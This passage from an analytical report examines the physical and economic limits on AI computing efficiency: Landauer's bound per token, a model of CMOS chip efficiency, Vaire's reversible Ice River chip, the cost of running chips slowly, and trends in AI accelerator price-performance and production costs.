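| 3,000 | 10¹⁷ | 4.0 OOMs | 17 dollars |
| 1,000,000 | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 1.5 OOMs | 5,600 dollars |

All three rows use the same physics, but their results span five orders of magnitude because of an assumption about circuit design. They also assume that each erasure dissipates exactly kT ln 2. If reliable operation takes 90 times that energy, chips that perform 3,000 erasures per FLOP have about two orders of magnitude of efficiency left to gain.

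### Two floors for one token

The choice of what to count matters even more for a token, the fragment of a word that a language model produces at each step. A typical model chooses each token from about 100,000 possibilities, so a token can carry at most 16.6 bits, and in ordinary English it carries about 4. *Photons = Tokens* uses 12 bits and multiplies by Landauer's bound to get a minimum energy of 3.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per token. It estimates that present systems use 1.8 joules per token, about 5 × 10¹⁹ times that minimum.

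That floor excludes the computation that produced the output. A model with 100 billion active parameters performs roughly 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, at one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The minimum energy for this computation is about 6 × 10⁻⁹ joules at 10 erasures per FLOP, eleven orders of magnitude above the floor for the output alone, and about 2 × 10⁻⁶ joules at 3,000 erasures per FLOP.

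The 12-bit floor is the least energy any machine could use to keep writing tokens into memory that it has to reuse. It would be the same for a brilliant model, a tiny one or a device that picked tokens at random, so it doesn't measure how much energy good answers require. Counting every operation gives the minimum energy for running one particular model on hardware that erases information as it computes. That minimum falls if somebody finds a model that does the same job with fewer operations.

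Only the limit based on the count of operations is much use for forecasting what AI services will cost. At present efficiency, all the electricity that the United States generated in 2023 would produce about 8 × 10¹⁸ tokens. The same electricity would produce about 3 × 10²⁷ tokens at the limit based on the operation count, assuming 10 erasures per FLOP, and about 4 × 10³⁸ at the 12-bit floor. Using the 12-bit floor to estimate how much chips could still improve would therefore overstate the room left by a factor of more than a hundred billion.

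Even when measured by operation count, the gap is larger than the chip figures suggest. At 10¹³ FLOP per joule, 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token should take 0.02 joules. *Photons = Tokens* gives 1.8 joules, about 90 times as much. Part of the difference arises because the paper assumes a larger model, which uses around 10¹² FLOP per token. Most of the rest comes from the energy used for moving data, cooling and power conversion, and from chips running below their peak speed.

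### A model of silicon chips

Landauer's bound would apply to any machine that erases bits. Ho and colleagues' limit applies only to CMOS, and they built it up from the parts of a chip that use energy:

energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

The first bracket is the energy lost in the transistors. The second is the energy lost in the wires between them, which store charge like small capacitors and waste it each time a signal changes. Ho and colleagues gave each quantity the range they thought achievable in the best possible chip:

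| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | 10 to 350 times Landauer's bound, for reliability |
| Switches per 4-bit FLOP | 30 to 3,000 | A bare multiplier, up to one with ten times the overhead |
| Wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads | A tenfold improvement, up to the present value |
| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | About five times the spacing of transistors |
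| Wires charged per 4-bit FLOP | 30 to 3,000 | One for each switch |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | About 0.7 volts in present chips |

The lowest number of switches comes from a 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at a time. Real chips also need circuits to direct the work. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation completed per cycle. If a tenth of them switch, that is about 15,000 switches, or roughly 900 when scaled down to 4 bits, which is already inside the range. The H100's energy per switch is much further from its limit, at about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules including the wires, or some 17,000 times Landauer's bound.

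So most of the remaining gain would have to come from switches and wires that use less energy. Lowering the voltage would help most, because the energy used in the wires is proportional to the square of the voltage. Going from 0.6 to 0.1 volts would cut that energy by a factor of 36. In theory transistors can work at 0.036 volts, but at that voltage a transistor that is on carries only about four times as much current as one that is off. Ho and colleagues judged that correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the energy savings. They also found that the current leaking through idle transistors was too small to matter at the voltages they allowed.

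To combine the ranges, they ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value for every quantity and calculates the result. Within each range, every order of magnitude was equally likely. The typical result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule at 4 bits. A multiplier's size grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so they divided by 16 to get the 16-bit limit of 2.9 × 10¹⁴, which gives the 200-fold headroom. The standard deviation was 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five in either direction, so the likely headroom is between about 40-fold and 1,000-fold.

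Ho and colleagues got their figure of 10³⁵ FLOP a year by multiplying the 16-bit limit by the world's primary energy use in 2021, about 5 × 10²⁰ joules. At Forethought's 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, the same energy would power about 10⁴⁰ operations at 8-bit precision.

The model is optimistic in that it includes the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits but not the long connections to memory. By the paper's figures, fetching one bit from DRAM on present hardware takes about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules, more than 30 times the energy of a 16-bit operation. A chip could reach the arithmetic limit and still use most of its energy fetching data from memory, unless designers also brought memory closer or reused each piece of data more often.

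In other respects, the estimate may be too low for whatever technology replaces CMOS. It excludes analogue computing, signals carried by light, carbon nanotubes, designs that compute inside the memory, and circuits that recover the energy used in each switch. Any of these could exceed 2.9 × 10¹⁴ without breaking a law of physics.

### Where present chips stand

Forethought's efficiency figure for present chips is seven times that of Ho and colleagues, who use 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, for an H100 at 16 bits. The difference comes from newer chips and lower-precision numbers. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, introduced in 2025, performs 1.1 × 10¹³ 4-bit operations per joule, almost exactly Forethought's figure. At 8 bits, Blackwell chips perform only about 4 × 10¹² operations per joule. Forethought therefore seems to have compared an 8-bit ceiling with 4-bit performance. Using 8 bits for both would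 raise its headroom from 6.5 to 6.9 OOMs, a small correction compared with the 2.5 OOMs that depend on the number of erasures.

The same conversion shows how much of the possible improvement in CMOS efficiency the newer chips have already achieved. Nvidia's chips usually run half as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers, and the last row is based on that ratio.

| Precision | Blackwell chips (FLOP per joule) | CMOS limit (FLOP per joule) | Headroom |
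|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 440 times |
| 8 bits | 4 × 10¹² | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 300 times |
| 16 bits | 2 × 10¹² | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 150 times |

At 16 bits, efficiency has risen by less than half since the H100. Most of the advertised improvement came from using shorter numbers, and developers can't repeat that many times because few bits are left to remove. If Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, doubles these figures, there will still be room for a 75- to 220-fold improvement. Ho and colleagues report that the efficiency of graphics processors such as the H100 has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, a 150-fold improvement would take nearly 20 years, and Forethought's 6.5 orders of magnitude would take almost 60.

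At 8 bits, the two ceilings are about 4.4 OOMs apart. Ho and colleagues' middle estimate has about 120 times as many switches per FLOP as Forethought's has erasures, and each switch uses about 60 times the energy of Landauer's bound. Wires and the spread of the simulated values account for the remaining factor of four. Both ceilings are consistent with the same physics, but Forethought's is for a machine that nobody knows how to build, while Ho and colleagues' is for the best version of a kind that factories already make.

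Neither study estimates the cost of reaching its ceiling. Getting close with CMOS would require much smaller transistors and much lower voltages, and transistors switch more slowly at lower voltages because they pass less current. Chip buyers have little reason to accept slower chips while electricity is such a small part of their costs. An owner who ran a chip at half speed would pay almost twice as much for each operation, even if doing so eliminated the whole power bill.

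## A reversible test chip: getting under Landauer's bound at a price

Landauer's bound applies only to steps that lose information, so a computer that can undo every step is not subject to it. Engineers have built small circuits of this kind since the 1990s, and in 2025 the London company Vaire Computing tested a silicon chip that recovers part of the energy it uses. These circuits save energy by running slowly, which raises the hardware cost per operation. Whether anyone will use them to get below the bound therefore depends on chip prices as well as physics.

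### Logic that runs backwards

The Toffoli gate is a reversible substitute for the AND gate. It has three inputs and three outputs, leaves the first two bits unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends as the AND of the other two. The eight possible inputs all give different outputs, so the gate loses no information, and applying it a second time restores the original bits. If the third bit starts as 1, the gate computes NAND (the opposite of AND), which is enough to build any logic circuit.

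A long calculation made of such gates leaves unwanted bits behind. As Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* recounts, Landauer thought these bits would soon fill the memory and concluded that reversible computing was a dead end. In 1973 his IBM colleague Charles Bennett found a solution that works for any program. The computer runs the calculation forwards, copies the answer into blank memory and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns every unwanted bit to its starting value and leaves only the input and the answer.

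It also takes about twice as long, and at the halfway point the memory still has to hold a record of every step. Bennett showed in 1989 how to use less memory by taking more time. The computer saves its state at intervals and uncomputes the older saved states as it goes. In a simple version, a calculation with eight equal stages takes 27 runs of single stages, some of them backwards, but never needs more than four saved states at once. Michael Frank, who helped design reversible chips at MIT in the 1990s and now works at Vaire, listed the minimum size of these overheads as an open problem in *Physical Limits of Computing* (2002).

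### Changing voltages slowly

Avoiding erasure would save little energy in an ordinary chip, because most of its heat comes from charging and discharging its wires and transistors, each of which acts like a small capacitor. To write a 1, the chip connects this capacitor directly to the supply voltage V, and the sudden rush of current wastes ½CV² of energy, where C is the capacitance. To write a 0, it drains the charge and wastes the same amount again, and a better transistor doesn't reduce either loss.

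Adiabatic switching raises the supply voltage gradually, so that the voltage across the transistor stays small. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, a paper on software for designing such circuits, gives the heat from a ramp of duration T as

heat per ramp = (RC ÷ T) × CV²

where R is the resistance that the current passes through. The formula holds when T is much longer than RC, which is roughly the time the capacitor takes to charge. A ramp lasting 20 times RC releases a tenth of the usual ½CV², and one lasting 40 times RC releases a twentieth. When the voltage ramps down again, the charge flows back into the power supply.

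Real circuits have some losses that don't depend on speed, and they leak current all the time:

heat per cycle = (RC ÷ T) × CV² + fixed losses + leakage power × T

Slowing down reduces the ramp loss but increases the leakage loss, and their sum is lowest when they are equal. If leakage starts at 1 percent of the ramp loss, running ten times slower minimizes the sum, cutting it about fivefold. Slowing down further increases it again. Frank likewise pointed out in 2002 that every technology that leaks has a maximum useful degree of reversibility.

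Adiabatic switching needs reversible logic to work well. Thornton explains that charge can return to the supply only along a conducting path, and that this path exists only if the circuit uncomputes the bit. A gate that erases the bit has to dump the charge, as ordinary circuits do. Thornton puts the energy of ordinary CMOS switching at about a million times Landauer's bound (for the H100, it is about 17,000 times). Reversible logic can therefore save energy long before chips get near the bound.

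Toffoli and the physicist Edward Fredkin imagined a machine that would avoid the trade-off between speed and heat. Its bits were frictionless billiard balls that would coast through a calculation without losing energy. Bennett calculated that tiny gravitational changes from turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would randomise the balls' paths within a few hundred collisions.

Earley (2022), in *A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems*, proved that every computer in thermal contact with its surroundings has a problem of this kind, even a quantum computer. Random heat causes errors, the machine has to correct them, and each correction pushes entropy into the surroundings. For the most efficient machine possible,

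heat per operation × time per operation ≥ a constant

The constant depends on the machine's energy and temperature. Halving the minimum heat doubles the time, and a computer that released no heat would take forever. Frank and Shukla (2021), in *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing*, had argued that reversible machines could let energy efficiency improve indefinitely, but left the minimum heat at a given speed for later work. Earley's result allows indefinite improvement if the machine can run ever more slowly.

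### Ice River

Hannah Earley co-founded Vaire in 2021 with the entrepreneur Rodolfo Rosini. Their first chip, Ice River, has shift registers and adders made of reversible logic, and a resonator to power them. A resonator is a circuit in which energy swings back and forth. Vaire's resonator produces a voltage that ramps up, holds steady and ramps down again, and this wave serves as both clock and power supply. In each cycle, energy flows from the resonator into the logic and back, and a driver replaces the energy lost as heat.

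Frank's group at MIT made four reversible chips between 1996 and 1999, including a 12-bit processor. Frank told Science News, in *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, that Ice River is the first chip with both reversible logic and this kind of power supply on board, and that neither saves a meaningful amount of energy without the other. Vaire made Ice River with a 22-nanometre process, several generations older than those used for leading AI chips. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives the chip's speed as 500 megahertz, a little over a quarter of the H100's.

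Vaire's published results use an energy recovery factor, which Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* defines as the energy in the logic divided by the energy lost as heat in each cycle. An ordinary chip loses all of that energy, so it has a factor of 1. The share of energy saved is 1 − 1 ÷ factor, and most of the confusion about how well the chip did comes from the difference between this share and the factor itself.

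| | Recovery factor | Energy saved |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | about 2 | 50% |
| Capacitor array, measured | 1.77 | 44% |
| Adder, measured | 1.41 | 29% |

The claim that Ice River halves energy use dates from May 2025, before anyone had tested the chip. Kahn (2025), in *Startup working on ‘reversible computing’ chip for AI says initial tests show*, says the figure came from simulations of the resonator. The test followed in August, and Science News reported a saving of around 30 percent, which matches the adder's result. The capacitor array saved more, but it only stores charge and does no computation, so the adder is the better guide to what a working chip would save.

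The baseline is less clear. Quantum Zeitgeist describes a comparison between the resonator and a standard square-wave driver, which switches the voltage abruptly, while Science News describes a comparison with a regular chip performing the same computation. The regular chip would be a harder test, because it can use simpler circuits. Thornton notes that most adiabatic designs carry every signal on two wires, which roughly doubles the number of devices, and charge every part of the circuit in every cycle, whether or not its bit has changed. An ordinary circuit uses energy only where bits change. If a tenth of them change in a typical cycle, an adiabatic version of the same size needs a recovery factor of about 10 to break even.

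Earley told Clarke, in *Vaire tips 'reversible computing' circuit that recycles 50% of energy*, that Vaire had put most of its effort into the resonator and kept the logic simple and unoptimised. Ice River is good evidence that a resonator on ordinary silicon can recover energy from working logic, but it is still very far from Landauer's bound. An H100 would need a recovery factor of about 17,000 to reach the bound on each switch. *Vaire Computing aims to tame the AI energy crisis* (von Hippel, 2025) mentions theoretical estimates that reversible chips could be up to 4,000 times as efficient as conventional ones. A 4,000-fold gain would still leave an H100 about four times above the bound.

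### After the first test

Vaire's second chip is meant to compete with conventional designs on performance, power and area, and the company is aiming for 1 gigahertz in production. In March 2025 it planned to have a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. Its AI Infra Summit entry, *Vaire Computing*, mentions production silicon "this decade". In April 2026, *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*, by the analyst Jon Peddie, still described the company's silicon as a proof of concept. The 2026 news on Vaire's website consists of press coverage and an award for Earley, with no measurements from a second chip.

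Progress on design methods outside Vaire in 2026 included Thornton's program, which converts an ordinary circuit design into a reversible, adiabatic one, a job that engineers have mostly done by hand. On 19 test circuits not used in developing the program, extra optimisation reduced the energy of 15, with a median result of 0.91 times the program's default. These estimates cover only the logic and exclude losses in the power supply, which could cancel the saving.

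The power supply may be the hardest part to scale up. DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, counts about a dozen research programmes that have made adiabatic test chips. Many of the chips worked as expected, but none led to a commercial product. DeBenedictis calls this a possible "infinite loop", in which each new project raises money to repeat an earlier demonstration.

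DeBenedictis blames the inductor, the coil or winding wire that stores energy in a resonator. The logic in a reversible chip draws about as much power as the logic in a conventional one, but the chip saves energy by recovering most of it. In a kilowatt AI chip, the inductors would have to take in and return roughly a kilowatt, a billion times a second, while losing very little. Superconducting inductors lose much less energy than metal ones and store more in the same space, but they have to be kept very cold, and DeBenedictis estimates that converting a chip like Nvidia's B200 would take hundreds of layers of them.

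### What it costs to slow down

Suppose an operator runs chips s times slower and buys s times as many to get the same work done. If the energy per operation falls in proportion, the cost of the work is

cost = K × s + E ÷ s

where K is the cost of hardware at full speed and E the cost of energy. The cost is lowest at s = √(E ÷ K), where the two terms are equal.

With hardware at 95 percent of the total cost and energy at 5 percent, the best s is 0.23. A value below 1 means that the ideal speed would be faster than full speed, so the best available choice is to run the chips at full speed. At half speed, energy would fall from 5 to 2.5 percent of the original bill, but hardware would rise from 95 to 190 percent.

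Cheaper hardware changes the answer:

| Fall in hardware price | Best slowdown | Further cut in total cost from slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | None |
| 19-fold | None | None |
| 100-fold | 2.3 times | 1.4-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 7 times | 3.7-fold |
| 1,000,000-fold | 230 times | 115-fold |

Running hardware more slowly saves money only when the hardware costs less than the energy it uses. Even if Nvidia sold the B200 at its production cost, electricity would be only about 28 percent of the total cost, so running the chip more slowly would not save money.

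The formula also favors reversible chips, since it ignores leakage and assumes that they cost no more to make. If they needed twice as much hardware, then after a 1,000-fold fall in price the best slowdown would be a factor of about 5 and the further saving would be 2.6-fold. Ice River's 29 percent cut in energy takes only 1.5 percent off the total bill, so a chip that cost 2 percent more per operation would cancel the gain.

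To reach Landauer's bound through slowing alone, an H100 would have to run about 17,000 times slower, at roughly 100,000 cycles a second. Hardware would have to become more than 300,000 times cheaper before this cost no more than running at full speed. Leakage in present transistors would probably make such a slowdown impossible, though better transistors would reduce the slowdown needed. A reversible computer can in principle pass the bound, but at today's prices even a small reduction in speed costs the buyer more than it saves.

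Von Hippel quotes a more attractive calculation from Earley, in which halving the clock speed cuts "energy" to a quarter. "Energy" here means the power each chip draws, which falls to a quarter because the chip does half as many operations per second and uses half the energy for each. Twice as many chips can then do the original work for half the power bill. Von Hippel adds that "you obviously have to buy more chips", and at present prices the extra chips cost far more than the electricity they save.

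With the power supply fixed, running at half speed would double the total computation but require four times as many chips, so the hardware cost of each operation would double. An operator might accept that if the alternative were to wait years for a grid connection.

Slowing down also becomes worthwhile sooner where heat is expensive to remove. Some quantum computers have control chips that work at 4 kelvin, and even an ideal refrigerator uses about 74 joules to move one joule of heat from there to room temperature. Counting the original joule, the energy cost rises 75-fold, and the formula then gives a best slowdown of about 2. DeBenedictis considers these controllers a realistic first use. One of them, Horse Ridge, gives off at most 165 milliwatts, and DeBenedictis estimates that a single layer of superconducting inductors of the same area could handle 425 milliwatts.

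Frank has long treated cost as the main test. In 2002 Frank wrote that reversible circuits might soon be cost-efficient where power is very scarce, but that it was an open question whether the approach could work cheaply at scale. Frank (2003) compared computing technologies by cost-efficiency. In *Mike Frank on reversible computing* (2014), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Frank called cost-efficient computing below Landauer's limit one of the most difficult engineering challenges of our time. Slides released by Sandia National Laboratories (2020) describe performance per unit of manufacturing cost as a key practical measure. In the talk *The Reversible Computing (RC) Scaling Path*, Frank asks forecasters to include realistic overheads in device speed, device size and algorithms.

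Frank is more optimistic about reversible computing than the formula suggests. Frank and Shukla argue that conventional computing is nearing limits in both energy efficiency and cost efficiency, and that reversible computing is the only general way past them. This could be right in the long run. If hardware keeps getting cheaper while the energy per operation stops falling, energy will eventually make up most of the cost of computing, and slower chips will save money overall. But the argument depends on a large fall in the price of hardware, which reversible logic doesn't provide.

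### Stacking cooler chips

Supporters of reversible computing reply that slow chips stay cool, so manufacturers can pack them closely together. In its white paper, Vaire accepts a lower clock speed and slightly more silicon in return for chips that extend upwards. Quanta Magazine suggests that close packing would save space, materials and the time spent moving data.

The physics supports the claim about heat. A chip running at a tenth of its normal speed does a tenth as many operations per second and releases a tenth as much heat for each, so it gives off a hundredth as much heat per second. A stack of a hundred such chips would do ten times the work of one full-speed chip and be no harder to cool, but its owner would have to buy a hundred chips to do what ten could do at full speed.

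*Engines of Parsimony* (Earley, 2020) derives this relationship for machines of any shape. Heat has to leave through the surface, so an ordinary computer's speed grows only with its surface area A. The best reversible computer's speed grows with √(A × V), where V is its volume. If a spherical machine becomes 100 times wider, the ordinary version can run 10,000 times as fast and the reversible version 100,000 times as fast. But the reversible version then contains a million times as much hardware, so each part runs at a tenth of its earlier speed. Stacking chips therefore increases the computation in a given space but reduces the computation per chip.

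Stacking could still save money on everything around the chips. By Cottier and colleagues' estimates, servers and networks roughly double the price of a bare AI chip. Eliminating all of that extra cost would about halve the cost of hardware, but slowing down starts to save money only after a 19-fold fall in hardware cost. Shorter connections would also save energy, perhaps a lot, but a conventional chip with its memory close by would get some of the same benefit. Science News similarly reports that denser packing can make up for slower chips, "but that ups the cost".

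Stacking would be a better answer if it made the transistors cheaper. DeBenedictis points to flash memory, in which manufacturers build many layers of storage without a matching increase in the most expensive production steps. Logic made the same way would lower K directly, and low heat would help make such stacks practical because a thick stack of ordinary logic would overheat. Vaire's white paper describes such a "volumetric computing future" but doesn't estimate what a layer would cost.

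## What AI chips cost, and why the price falls

Slow, cool chips would save money only if hardware became much cheaper. Hardware is getting cheaper relative to its computing speed. Epoch AI estimated the sales and prices of 24 AI accelerators, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI, from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. Computing speed per dollar rose by about 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. If that rate continued for five years, a developer with a fixed budget could buy about seven times as much computing speed, which would raise the cost ceiling.

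### What a dollar buys

For each quarter, Epoch AI divided the combined speed of all the chips sold by the total that buyers paid, in 2025 dollars, so popular chips count for more than rare ones. The prices cover a chip on its module but not the server around it. The speeds come from the manufacturers' data sheets and are peak figures that real workloads rarely reach.

Chips differ in the number formats they support, so Epoch AI multiplied each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the numbers it was processing. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so its score is about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ bit-operations per second in either format.

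Most of the growth came late. Until mid-2024, when H100s accounted for most of the spending, price-performance rose only 6 percent a year. Blackwell chips then went from 20 percent of spending in the last quarter of 2024 to 79 percent a year later, and price-performance grew at a rate of roughly 100 percent a year. Growth had slowed again by the end of the series, and Epoch AI's figures imply a rise of only about 2 percent between the third and fourth quarters of 2025. The 49 percent figure depends on fitting a trend line through all twelve quarters, and comparing just the first quarter with the last gives 40 percent a year.

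Longer comparisons give a similar rate. After inflation, a GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016, but it is roughly 200 times as fast, so it does about 37 times as much computation per dollar. That is again growth of 49 percent a year over nine years. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) puts the growth in computation per dollar at about 1.5-fold a year for the past six decades.

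### From the H100 to the GB300

On Epoch AI's scale, an H100 at its 2025 price scores 1 and a GB300 scores 2.3. The two chips' speeds, prices and sizes show roughly where the improvement came from:

| Change from the H100 to the GB300 | Effect on price-performance |
|---|---|
| Extra speed in 4-bit arithmetic | 1.5 times |
| More arithmetic from the same area of silicon | 1.25 times |
| Lower price for the same area of silicon | 1.2 times |

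Nvidia designed the GB300 to run three times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers, rather than the usual two times, and Epoch AI's score for the chip is consistent with its 4-bit speed. For a developer who trains models with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, the GB300 would score only about 1.5.

The other two gains are smaller than the headline speeds suggest because the GB300 is a bigger chip. It has two pieces of silicon, or dies, each about as large as the H100's single die. It performs 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100 and costs about 1.65 times as much.

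### Price and production cost

Google's TPU v6e scores 5.9, more than twice the GB300's score. Much of the gap comes from how Epoch AI counted the prices. Google designed its TPUs for its own data centres and did not sell them directly during this period, so the study uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners. For Nvidia's chips, it uses the selling price, which includes Nvidia's profit.

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts that profit, the gross margin, at about 80 percent of the chip's price. At production cost, a B200 would score around 10, well above the TPU, although the TPU's figure still includes the manufacturing partner's margin.

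Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026) puts Nvidia's company-wide gross margin at 75 percent and attributes its high chip prices to a shortage of supply and of good alternatives. More supply or stronger competition could therefore lower prices. At a 50 percent margin, a B200 that now sells for $35,000 would sell for $12,800, raising price-performance about 2.7-fold with no change in the technology. Selling the chip at its production cost of $6,400 would raise price-performance about 5.5-fold, as much as four years of growth at the recent rate. Nvidia could hardly go that far, because the production cost excludes research and software. Any gain from eliminating the margin would also be a one-time gain.

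The production cost also includes other firms' profits. SK hynix, one of the three main makers of memory chips, had an operating margin of 80 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"* (박, 2026). Part of what Nvidia records as the cost of memory is therefore its supplier's margin, which could fall too.

### Inside a B200

| Part | Cost | Share of production cost |
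|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 | 45% |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Dies and memory lost in packaging | $1,000 | 16% |
| Logic dies | $900 | 14% |
| Power parts, circuit board, final assembly and testing | $500 | 8% |

The logic dies do the arithmetic, but they cost less than a third as much as the memory. Epoch AI assumes a price of $17,000 for a wafer, the 30-centimetre disc of silicon on which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC prints the dies. A little over 60 dies of this size fit on a wafer, and about 38 of them work if the yield is 60 percent. Each working die therefore costs about $450, and a B200 needs two.

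High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of stacked memory chips that sit beside the logic dies and supply them with data quickly. The B200 has 192 gigabytes of it, at about $15 a gigabyte. Packaging joins the memory and the dies into one unit, and if this step fails, the manufacturer loses both. At a packaging yield of 80 percent, these losses add about $1,000 to the cost of each working chip.

Memory's share of the cost was already rising. Epoch AI estimates that memory went from 52 percent of component spending on Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon AI chips in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025. Packaging fell from 19 to 15 percent, while logic stayed at 13 or 14 percent. Memory's share rose partly because designers use more of it. Nvidia's B200 has 2.4 times as much memory as its H100.

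In 2026 the large price increases were in ordinary memory. Buyers began negotiating their 2026 HBM contracts in May 2025, when suppliers were in a weak position, and TrendForce's market research note *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding* (2025) forecast that HBM prices would rise only slightly for the year, even after renegotiation. Ordinary memory then ran short, and TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast that contract prices for server memory would rise by about 270 percent during 2026. The same production lines make both HBM and ordinary memory (S&P Global, 2026), so the two compete for factory space.

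HBM prices are likely to catch up in 2027. Sean (2026), in *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*, reports a forecast that they will rise from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit, or from about $13 to $30 per gigabyte. At that price, the memory in a B200 would cost about $5,700. Including the more expensive memory wasted in failed packages, the chip's production cost would rise from $6,400 to almost $10,000.

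The other parts matter less. TSMC reportedly plans to charge 5 to 10 percent more for advanced wafers in 2027, and a further 10 to 15 percent to customers who want extra capacity (Shilov, 2026, *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services*). It is also reportedly considering a 20 percent increase for CoWoS, the packaging that the B200 uses (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*). At their largest, these increases would together add about $500 to the cost of making a B200, or between 1 and 2 percent of its selling price. However, fewer Blackwell packages fail now than in early production, which has reduced packaging losses.

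Buyers will notice the memory prices first. Fortune reports that many servers with Nvidia chips will cost over 15 percent more from early 2027. Chip designers are also trying to use less memory, and TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) reports that Nvidia is considering shorter memory stacks for its Rubin Ultra chip. Using less memory could distort Epoch AI's price-performance figures, which count only arithmetic. A chip with less memory could look like a better buy even though its processors spent more time waiting for data.

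### How smaller transistors raise the cost

The thinnest parts of a modern transistor are about 5 nanometres across, or roughly twenty silicon atoms. At this size, a few misplaced atoms can change how a transistor behaves, and electrons leak through barriers that would have stopped them in older designs. Manufacturers can still make these transistors, but they need more steps, tighter control and better machines. They print the smallest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machines work in a vacuum and focus it with mirrors, and each machine costs well over $100 million.

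TechNews' *傳台積電 2027 年調漲晶圓代工價格！先進、成熟製程最高漲 10%* (2026) attributes TSMC's planned price increases to the rising cost of materials, chipmaking equipment and factories abroad. Only some of these added costs come from the physics of small transistors, since a factory in a more expensive country costs more whatever it makes.

Newer manufacturing processes have raised wafer prices only modestly so far. Epoch AI estimates that a wafer costs $17,500 on TSMC's 5-nanometre process and $20,000 on the newer 3-nanometre process. Each working transistor still gets cheaper if the newer process fits over 14 percent more of them on a wafer. Logic is also a small part of a B200's price, so even a tenfold rise in wafer costs would add only about $10,000. If transistors stopped improving, buyers would probably lose more from missing out on faster chips than from higher silicon costs.

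Research is getting more expensive too. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat progress as the product of two numbers:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* reports that doubling transistor density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) puts the corresponding fall in research productivity at about 6.8 percent a year. At that rate, the industry has to double its research effort every ten years to keep the same pace. If the effort stopped growing, progress would slow but not stop. A density that doubled every two years would be doubling every four years a decade later.

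A reply in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions the word "harder". After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add 32 million times as much density as the first. The reply uses a figure of 25 times as many researchers, so each one would now add over a million times as much density. This is a fair objection to the claim that researchers have become less productive, but it does little to help forecast chip prices. What a buyer gets for a fixed budget depends on the percentage improvement, and each percentage point now takes more research.

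### Can better designs make up for it?

Blackwell is good evidence that price-performance can keep improving, at least for a while, without a new generation of transistors. TSMC makes both the H100 and the Blackwell-based GB300 with versions of its 5-nanometre process, yet Nvidia more than doubled price-performance between them. Peak speeds may understate the improvement. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, reports that Blackwell chips produce up to 30 times as many tokens per second on the largest current models as the H100's generation did a year earlier. That comparison includes a year of software improvements and isn't adjusted for price.

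It is less clear how often designers can repeat this. Numbers can't get much shorter than 4 bits. Putting two dies in a package raises its speed but takes twice as much silicon. Getting more 8-bit arithmetic out of each square millimetre gave a gain of only 25 percent in about three years, or 8 percent a year. Nvidia's Rubin chips use a 3-nanometre process, so they may do better.

AI could help by doing some of the research. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI has already optimised circuits in production chips. On Bloom and colleagues' figures, if AI doubled the industry's research output, it would make up for about ten years of falling research productivity. But chip research also depends on physical tests, which are harder to speed up. Epoch AI estimates that a chip spends about eight weeks in packaging, final assembly and testing after TSMC has finished the wafer. More researchers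 could run more tests at once, but they would still have to wait for each result.

High chip prices also fund some of the research that might lower them. A company with a 75 percent gross margin can afford to hire many more chip designers, so research effort may keep growing for years even as each improvement takes more work.

### What a cost ceiling would look like

If the price of computation reached a floor, new chips would stop offering more computation per dollar than the chips they replaced. The cost ceiling would then rise only if spending rose. One year without improvement would not be enough to show that the price had reached a floor. Price-performance barely rose from early 2023 to mid-2024 because the next generation of chips had not yet arrived.

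Profit margins help show whether high chip prices reflect a shortage or a floor set by production costs. In a shortage, buyers bid prices up while production costs stay much the same, so margins grow. If chips had instead become too hard to improve cheaply, production costs would make up most of the price, leaving little margin for competition to reduce.

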